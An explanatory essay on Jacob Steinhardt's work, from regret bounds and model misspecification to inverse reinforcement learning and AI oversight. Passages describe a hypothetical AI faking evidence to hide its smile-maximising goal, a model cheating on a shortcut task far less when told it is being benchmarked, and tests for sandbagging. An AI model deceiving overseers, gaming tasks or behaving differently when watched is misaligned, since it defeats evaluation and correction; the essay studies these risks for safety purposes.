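In 2012 Steinhardt recommended multiplicative weights for rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player can lose every round. The player treats "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" as three advisers. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Whatever the opponent does, the three moves' scores sum to 0 in each round, so the best fixed move averages at least 0 over the game. The scores have a range of 2, which doubles the bound, so over 1,000 rounds the player's expected average is at least −2√(ln 3 / 2000), or about −0.05.

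A player who picks each move at random averages 0 against anyone. The algorithm gives up a little of that security to win against weak opponents. Against someone who plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each, paper averages 0.25, so the algorithm averages at least 0.20, while the random player still averages 0.

An opponent who cycles through rock, paper and scissors is also weak, but no fixed move averages more than 0 against the cycle, so the three advisers don't help. The player can add advisers who each follow a rule for responding to the opponent's last move. There are 27 such rules, and one of them beats the cycle every time after the first round. The larger set raises the possible shortfall to 0.08, but the guaranteed average against this opponent rises to about 0.92.

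### The secret random numbers

These guarantees depend on the opponent not knowing which move the player is about to draw. In the 2012 thread, Yudkowsky objected that worst-case analysis is often unfair because the opponent can read a deterministic player's code but can't see a random player's source of numbers.

He had made the case at length in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, which compares two ways of combining yes-or-no predictions from n experts. Both halve an expert's weight after each mistake. The deterministic version follows the side with more weight and makes at most 2.41(m + log₂ n) mistakes, where m is the best expert's number of mistakes. The random version picks a side with probability proportional to its weight, and its expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39m + 2 ln n. With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 100 mistakes, the bounds are about 251 for the deterministic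 version and 145 for the random one.

Yudkowsky argues that the random version is no better at predicting, since its lower bound would no longer hold if the opponent had a copy of its random numbers. He therefore expects that, as long as some experts are right more than half the time, the deterministic version will do better on real problems, where the environment usually isn't an opponent that can predict the algorithm's choices.

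Steinhardt thought the assumption fairly described the situations people care about, because a player can hide the source of their random numbers. In June 2014 he conceded that anyone who knows the probability distribution of their environment has a deterministic strategy at least as good as any random one. But people often don't know it, and a player can lose at rock-paper-scissors to anyone who is better at the game, not only to a superintelligence. He also returned to software design. If a component works only when its inputs follow a certain distribution, no single input can show whether they do, and every program that relies on the component inherits the same requirement.

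A commenter on the 2014 essay gave an example in which no opponent chooses the outcomes. One expert always backs horse A, another always backs horse B, and the two horses win alternately. Someone who follows whichever expert is ahead, and tosses a coin when they are tied, is right 25% of the time. The random version with halved weights is right about 42% of the time. Neither expert is right more than half the time, so the example doesn't refute Yudkowsky's prediction, but it shows a simple pattern doing as much damage as an opponent could.

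The dispute matters less for horse betting, because a bettor who can split each stake among the advisers in proportion to their weights will lose exactly the weighted average of their losses. The bound then holds without random numbers, even if an opponent knows everything about the bettor. A rock-paper-scissors player needs secrecy because a single move can't be split between rock and paper.

### Worlds where nothing helps

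Measuring regret also helps with hopeless worlds, where all actions do equally badly. Such worlds make it impossible to choose between actions using the 2012 essay's worst-case rule, but no action has any regret in them.

Suppose someone has to decide whether to take precautions that cost 10. They consider a hopeless world, a dangerous world where precautions prevent a loss of 100, and a safe world where precautions are a waste.

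| Action | Utility: hopeless | Utility: dangerous | Utility: safe | Worst utility | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take precautions | −100 | −10 | −10 | −100 | 10 |
| Do nothing | −100 | −100 | 0 | −100 | 90 |

Taking precautions gives a smaller worst regret but the same worst utility, so it doesn't make the person safe. In the 2012 thread, Steinhardt distinguished optimising for the worst case from guaranteeing a required level of performance. Suppose policy A yields at least 1, policy B yields at least 2, and the problem requires 3. An algorithm that optimises the worst case will choose B. Someone who needs a guarantee will reject both and look for a new policy or another assumption they can justify. In the precautions example, no policy can guarantee more than −100 until someone finds a reason to rule out the hopeless world.

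Regret also stops being useful if, for every action, there is some world where only that action is disastrous, because every action then has the same high worst-case regret. Steinhardt raised this problem in 2014. He wrote that with no assumptions at all, moving a speck of dust might make the universe explode, and that a Bayesian merely gives this possibility a low prior probability. He considered assuming that a program of fewer than 10¹⁵ bits determines the consequences of an agent's actions. This assumption rules out too little, because almost any such program has a slightly longer variant that behaves identically until the present decision and then imposes an enormous penalty.

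### The smiling-faces problem

Yudkowsky asked how Steinhardt's favourite algorithm would handle an AI that maximises smiles. At first the AI gets smiles by making people happy, and its programmers conclude that it wants people to be happy. Once it is clever enough, it realises that it should preserve their mistake, and it fakes evidence to do so. When its technology is advanced enough, it fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. Yudkowsky called this the Context Change Problem and had long used it to argue against seeking guarantees from an AI's past good behaviour.

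Multiplicative weights would not solve this problem. If one adviser recommends making people happy and another recommends producing smiles, they have the same losses and keep the same weight while their recommendations agree, so the record gives no reason to prefer either. The bound also limits only average regret. An average regret of 0.03 over 10,000 rounds allows about 300 rounds with the largest possible loss, and one such round might end the experiment.

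Yudkowsky's rough proposal was a Bayesian AI that learns what to value and asks its programmers when its model is ambiguous. Steinhardt thought the scenario a poor test of any technique, because every answer involved so much hand-waving, but he sketched a frequentist counterpart. The AI would learn online and have an extra action, "query programmer", with a small fixed penalty such as 0.001. It would also need an upper limit on how much regret each of its other actions could cause. If it could show that an action would cause less than 0.001 regret, it would act, and otherwise it would ask. It would ask less often as it learned. Steinhardt admitted he had no method for computing these limits, and said that Yudkowsky's proposal left just as much unspecified.

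He also doubted that the problem would arise, claiming that any agent able to function at close to a human level would be robust to changes of context. A commenter replied that people often handle such changes badly. The claim also doesn't address part of Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the AI understands the new context perfectly well and remains competent throughout, but its programmers are wrong about what it is trying to do.

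### Actions that change what comes later

Even a correct regret bound can be misleading when actions affect later losses. Regret is usually defined by comparing the learner's losses with those a fixed action would have had in the same rounds, even though playing that action could have led to different rounds. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that regret loses much of its meaning in this setting.

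In one repeated game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the opponent cooperates first and then copies the player's previous move, a player who always defects gets 1 point per round after the first. Cooperating in any of those rounds would have scored 0 against the opponent's actual move, so the player has no regret by the usual definition. Yet always cooperating would have earned 3 points per round.

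Arora and colleagues propose measuring policy regret, which compares the player's loss with what the player would have lost by using one fixed action from the start. They prove that no algorithm can keep average policy regret close to zero against every opponent with an unlimited memory. The opponent in their proof picks one opening move to penalize. If the player makes that move, they lose 1 in every later round whatever they do, and otherwise they lose nothing. A player who opens at random from three moves has an expected loss of about a third of a point per round. The usual regret is zero after the penalized opening because all choices then lose equally, and for the same reason an AI would have no further regret after filling the universe with smiling faces.

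A guarantee is possible if the opponent remembers only a limited number of rounds. The player can repeat each choice for a block of rounds, so that the effects of earlier choices wear off and the player can see how the current one performs. This slows learning, with average policy regret falling in proportion to 1/T^(1/3) instead of 1/√T. Repeating choices doesn't help with an action whose effects never wear off.

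*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies permanent mistakes in a setting where a learner can consult a mentor a limited number of times. It proves that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But it also gives an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero if the mentor's policy is of a kind that ordinary online learning could learn.

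Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that must also earn high rewards. They give the example of two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can't tell which is which can learn only by trying one, and it may then be stuck with low reward. In situations unlike any it has met before, their agent asks what the mentor would do before acting. Over time, its average performance approaches the mentor's and it asks less and less often.

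This is close to Steinhardt's "query programmer", with the proof his sketch lacked. It doesn't settle the argument with Yudkowsky in favour of frequentism, because, as Plaut and colleagues note, Vanessa Kosoy had already obtained a related guarantee in 2019 with a Bayesian method, for a finite number of states and hypotheses. In both approaches, the learner avoids permanent mistakes by asking someone who knows better.

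The 2025 guarantee assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. It also weakens quickly as n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, increases. Over T rounds, the bound on total regret grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so with ten dimensions, halving the bound on average regret takes about four million times as many rounds. The guarantee also applies only if the agent runs this algorithm, and the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario has good reason not to ask for help.

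### Behaviour in tests and in use

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, provide evidence that bears on Steinhardt's claim that capable agents would be robust to changes of context. They compared how six AI models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six had lower success rates in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong.

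That gap is the opposite of the one Yudkowsky worried about, since the models did better in use. But peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a change in the direction he feared in Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Given a task with a tempting shortcut, the model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Anyone who had tested Fable 5.2 only with that line would have badly underestimated how often it cheats on this task without it. The result doesn't show that the model has hidden aims, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The comparison also uses only one task.

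## Wrong models in Steinhardt's later AI safety research

In the smiling-faces story, programmers misread what an AI is trying to do. In 2017 Steinhardt published two posts about the reverse mistake, in which an AI misreads what people value because its model of them is wrong. The 2012 essay barely discussed this problem. Around 2017 he was also developing methods whose guarantees need few assumptions about the data, which continued a main theme of the essay.

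### Why more data does not help

In the first post, *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt illustrates the problem of misspecified models with a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve.

Suppose the true relationship is y = x², and the data cover values of x between 0 and 1. The line with the smallest average squared error is y = x − 1/6. Within that range it is never off by more than 1/6, but at x = 3 it predicts about 2.8, while the true value is 9. Data between 2 and 3 would instead give a line with a slope of 5, which predicts about −6.2 at x = 0.

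A larger sample only brings the fitted slope closer to 1. Steinhardt contrasts this with overfitting, where a model has so much freedom that it fits the noise in a small sample. More data fixes overfitting but not misspecification, because the best line in one range is a bad line in another. The Bayesian who allowed a fair coin only two probabilities of heads, 0.2 and 0.7, had a single best wrong answer, but here the best wrong answer depends on the range the data came from. This makes a misspecified model especially vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained and those in which it is used.

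One reader objected that a capable Bayesian system would try other curves and soon settle on a quadratic. That is true if the data are informative enough. If each y has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, it takes about 1,400 points between 0 and 1 to have an 80% chance of detecting the curve with a standard test. Someone who is ready to replace a wrong model can therefore use more data to discover that it is wrong. Another reader doubted that anyone could build a correct model of a person, since that might mean modelling every neuron.

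### A variable labelled "values"

Steinhardt was mainly worried about latent variables, which are quantities in a model that nobody observes directly. For instance, an economist might explain what shoppers buy by giving each of them a utility function. Steinhardt points out that the variable labeled "the utility function" is whatever helps the model predict purchases, which may not be the shopper's actual utility function. The shopper may not even have preferences that a utility function can represent.

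In his example, people want cold drinks on warm days, but the model has no information about temperature. Suppose they choose a cold drink on 80% of warm days and 20% of cool ones, and that 75% of weekend days and 25% of weekdays in the data happened to be warm. Cold drinks then make up 65% of weekend purchases and 35% of weekday ones. The model predicts these rates correctly, but it represents people as liking cold drinks more at weekends. On a cool weekend, it still predicts 65% when the true figure is 20%.

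As a remedy, Steinhardt proposes judging a model by its predictions across many situations, including hypothetical ones. The model would then have to be right about any feature of a utility function that could affect someone's choice in one of those situations. He admits that it is unclear how to train a model this way, since the hypothetical situations usually don't happen. A reader who worked on causal inference didn't see how this would get around misspecification, because predictions about hypothetical situations also need a correct model. The remedy works better as a standard for judging models than as a method for building them. Like the 2012 essay's worst-case rule, it requires good performance in many possible worlds.

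### Alice, Bob and the 100-day task

Steinhardt wrote the second post with the AI researcher Owain Evans. It is about inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed it as a way for AI systems to learn human values. In the Bayesian version that Steinhardt and Evans describe, the unknown is a reward function R, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and

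P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × ∏ P(action | situation, R).

The last factor is the likelihood, which describes how a person who wanted R would act. The 2012 essay took the likelihood as given, but here it is the part most likely to be wrong. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a model that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. Someone who keeps forgetting a password may appear to want to reset it.

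Steinhardt and Evans simulated Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and finishing raises it by R, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never. In one model, Alice was rational apart from random mistakes. After six days of delay, this model assigned a very high probability to R being less than 1. When she did the task, the model fit all her behavior with a high rate of mistakes, and its estimate of R returned roughly to its starting value.

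The other model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give too much weight to the present. In a simple version, anything t days away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its full value. Suppose doing the work is worth −1 to Alice and finishing is worth 2.5, with the reward coming a day after the work. Working today is then worth 2.5/2 − 1 = 0.25 to her, while working tomorrow seems to be worth 2.5/3 − 1/2, or about 0.33. She makes the same comparison every day, so she puts the work off until the last possible day. Steinhardt and Evans knew to add this weakness as a hypothesis, so this model never became confident that Alice didn't care about the task.

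A wrong account of someone's motives can also predict their behaviour well. Suppose a person does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal but mispredicts two days is right only 98% of the time, so selecting for predictive accuracy favours the false account. If a shortcut to the goal appears, that account predicts that the person will ignore it.

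Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that someone who understands a person's goal could also predict finer details, such as how the person pursues it. They reply that this didn't happen with language. According to linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, but models that treated text as a simple sequence of words had been better at predicting the next word.

The hardest case for Steinhardt's own remedy is Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment for addiction worked for everyone. The theory that Bob values smoking makes accurate predictions across a wide range of hypothetical situations, but it may still be false, because Bob may be addicted and in denial about the harm. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard methods would not learn a person's true values even from unlimited data on random hypothetical situations. One alternative is to rely on choices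 that people make after careful reflection, but they considered turning this into a safe and practical algorithm an open problem.

### Which errors reward inference tolerates

The examples of Bob and Alice show that some errors in a model of human behaviour are serious. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out mathematically which errors are harmless. They consider a learner that has unlimited data but assumes the wrong link between a person's reward function and their behaviour. The error is harmless if the reward function the learner infers is still equivalent to the true one. Equivalence can mean that the same behaviour is best under both functions or, more strictly, that both rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

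| Assumption about the person | Errors that preserve the best behaviour | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational: chooses better actions exponentially more often | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong estimate of how random the person is |
| Maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness (causal entropy) | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

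The Boltzmann model can therefore still learn the best behaviour from someone who takes the best action nine times in ten and otherwise picks at random. But it fails with Alice, who waits on eight days when it would be better to work, because her most frequent action is the wrong one, which breaks the condition in the table.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate, which is how much less a person values later rewards than earlier ones. Suppose someone would get the same benefit, worth 1, from a reward today or tomorrow, but counts tomorrow's at 0.9 of its value, so she slightly prefers today's. An observer knows that today's reward is worth 1 to her, but thinks she counts tomorrow's at only 0.5 of its value. To explain her weak preference, the observer concludes that tomorrow's reward is worth 1.8, since 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. An assistant that uses this figure with the correct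 discount rate will value waiting at 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 and make her wait, even though she prefers today's reward.

The models are also not robust to mistakes about how actions change the environment, except in special cases. These results are all-or-nothing, and Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount rate to give a nearly correct reward function. Even so, the results make the concern in the 2017 posts more precise. A learner can be wrong about how often people make mistakes and still find out what they want most, but it has less room for error about how they think about the future.

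### Contracts for machine learning

In 2012 Steinhardt recommended guarantees for software whose developers can't foresee every use. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and three co-authors apply a similar idea to machine learning. They write that most systems come with an implicit contract that promises good performance only if the training and test distributions are identical. This condition is hard to check and rarely holds. For instance, a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings may be wrong but highly confident when there is background noise. In 2014 Steinhardt had claimed that any agent near human level would be robust to changes of context, but he and his co-authors treat such changes as an open problem for machine learning.

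One response to misspecification is to use a model flexible enough to contain the truth. But Amodei and colleagues point out that even a learner that considers every computer program can use finite data to choose only among programs up to a certain length, and describing the world may require a longer one.

Amodei and colleagues also discuss partially specified models, which make assumptions about only some features of the data. For example, a model might assume that y = w·x + v, where the noise v averages zero at every value of x, and assume nothing else about how v is distributed. This is enough to recover w, and the resulting predictions remain the best available if the distribution of x changes. It would not help with the straight line fitted to x², however, because the curve lies above the line near x = 0 and x = 1 and below it in between, so v does not average zero at every x. They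 also ask whether such models can handle complex situations or will only ever give cautious predictions in simple ones.

In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) use a partially specified model to estimate a system's error rate on unlabelled test data. They assume that each input has three parts that are independent once the correct label is fixed. A simple version has three yes-or-no classifiers, each equally accurate whether the correct answer is yes or no. If they make independent mistakes and are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of cases. These agreement rates are enough to calculate the accuracies, given some assurance that the classifiers haven't swapped yes and no. Without that assurance, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would fit the same rates.

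Steinhardt and Liang's method also works for systems that output probabilities. It estimated errors accurately on images of handwritten digits, even when the test images looked very different from the training images. But they built each image from three separate pictures of the same digit so that the independence assumption would hold. They call this assumption the most restrictive part of their framework, and the experiment doesn't show how often it holds in real data.

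### Resilience

Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017), in *Resilience*, ask how well one can recover the mean of the original points in a dataset after an adversary has added arbitrary ones. Their answer depends on how resilient the original points are. A set is resilient if deleting a few of its points cannot move the mean far. Formally, it is (σ, ε)-resilient around a value μ if every subset containing at least a fraction 1 − ε of its points has a mean within σ of μ.

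Suppose that 90 out of 100 readings lie within 1 of their own mean, the other 10 could be anything, and nobody knows which are which. The deviations of the 90 good readings from their mean sum to zero, so after deleting any 10 of them, the remaining deviations sum to at most 10 in absolute value. The mean of the remaining 80 therefore differs from the original mean by at most 10/80 = 0.125, which makes the good readings resilient with σ = 0.125 and ε = 10/90.

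The statistician now looks for any set of 90 readings that is resilient to the same degree. At least one such set exists, because the good readings form one. Any such set shares at least 80 readings with the good set, since at most 10 of its 90 readings can be bad. The mean of the shared readings is within 0.125 of the centre of each set, so the two centres are at most 0.25 apart. The statistician can therefore recover the true mean to within 0.25 without identifying the bad readings.

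By comparison, if ten readings out of 100 are each 1,000 too high, they move the ordinary average by 100. The median is safer but can still be off by 1. If 45 good readings lie 1 below their mean and 45 lie 1 above it, adding ten high readings puts the median 1 above that mean.

The simple search is impractical because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 90 readings out of 100. Steinhardt and colleagues also give efficient algorithms for data whose variance is bounded. In his doctoral thesis, *Robust learning* (2018), Steinhardt applies such methods to clustering and optimisation.

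Like the frequentist methods in the 2012 essay, resilience gives a worst-case guarantee against an adversary and doesn't need a prior. It goes further than those methods because it needs no likelihood for the good readings and allows a tenth of the data to follow no model at all. But the guarantee depends on an assumption about the number of bad readings. With 20 bad readings and 80 good ones, the same argument would give a bound of only 0.67.

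Resilience also wouldn't have helped with Alice, because it protects against a corrupted minority of the data, and a model that ignores procrastination is wrong about ordinary behaviour. If all 100 readings came from an instrument that reads 2 too high, the method would reliably give a mean about 2 too high.

### From guarantees to measurement

By 2021 Steinhardt was teaching misspecification to students at Berkeley. His lecture *Robustness and Model Mis-specification* (2021) uses the example of the Framingham risk score, which predicts heart disease from data on 5,209 people in one Massachusetts town. The town is mostly white, and the score is inaccurate for some other groups. His slides show that a simple model can extrapolate badly because it is misspecified, while a complex one can fit the data and still give erratic predictions elsewhere. Steinhardt then presents pre-training, in which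 a model first learns from large amounts of unlabelled text, as a way to make models more robust. The slides also note that models with higher accuracy on familiar data often do better on unfamiliar data, but this is an observed pattern and is not guaranteed to hold.

Steinhardt co-founded the non-profit research lab Transluce and is now its chief executive, according to LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt*. Much of the lab's work measures what large AI models do. In March 2025 Steinhardt introduced Docent, a tool for analysing long records of AI agents at work. In June 2025 Transluce proposed a method for finding a lower bound on how often a model's responses fit a plain-language description, according to 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, *3b1b Talent*. A lower bound can show that a model misbehaves at least that often, but the worst-case guarantees that Steinhardt defended in 2014 would require an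 upper bound.

In *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026), Steinhardt proposes training one AI model to answer questions about another. The first step is to turn each question into a computer program. To test for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly in tests, a program could generate 20 tasks and run the model on them with and without the label "safety eval". Another model would grade the answers from 0 to 10, and the program would report whether the average grade fell by more than 1.5 when the label was present. The oversight model would learn to predict the outputs of many such programs, including which kinds of task produce a large drop.

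Steinhardt describes this as Bayesian inference, and hypothesises that it can express any well-defined question about oversight. He writes that the training data "can never be 'wrong'", because running a program gives the correct output. The plan also avoids an obstacle raised in 2017, that nobody can rerun Bob's life with a treatment for addiction. Researchers can rerun an AI model with different prompts, retrain it or change its internal activity.

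The problem of labels remains, even though the data correctly record what the program measured. A drop of 1.5 points might have a cause other than sandbagging, such as the label confusing the model. Steinhardt also wants to ask whether a model has an objective that it wouldn't report, and an objective is a latent variable, like Bob's values.

Transluce's *Research* page lists work on predicting the effects of further training, published in November 2026, and investigations of AI agents that targeted government websites. Transluce has also agreed to spend six weeks inside OpenAI assessing the company's own alignment tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the aim is to find out how well those tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation.

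Steinhardt does not appear to have said publicly that his early essays led to any of this research. On an old Stanford web page, he lists the 2012 and 2014 essays and names "machine learning with contracts" as a research direction, but doesn't connect them. Amodei and colleagues credit informal writing on AI safety by two of the six authors as an inspiration. In Steinhardt's case, that probably means his 2015 essay on the safety of AI systems. The name of his blog, Bounded Regret, recalls the guarantees he defended in 2014, but it is weak evidence of where his later ideas came from.
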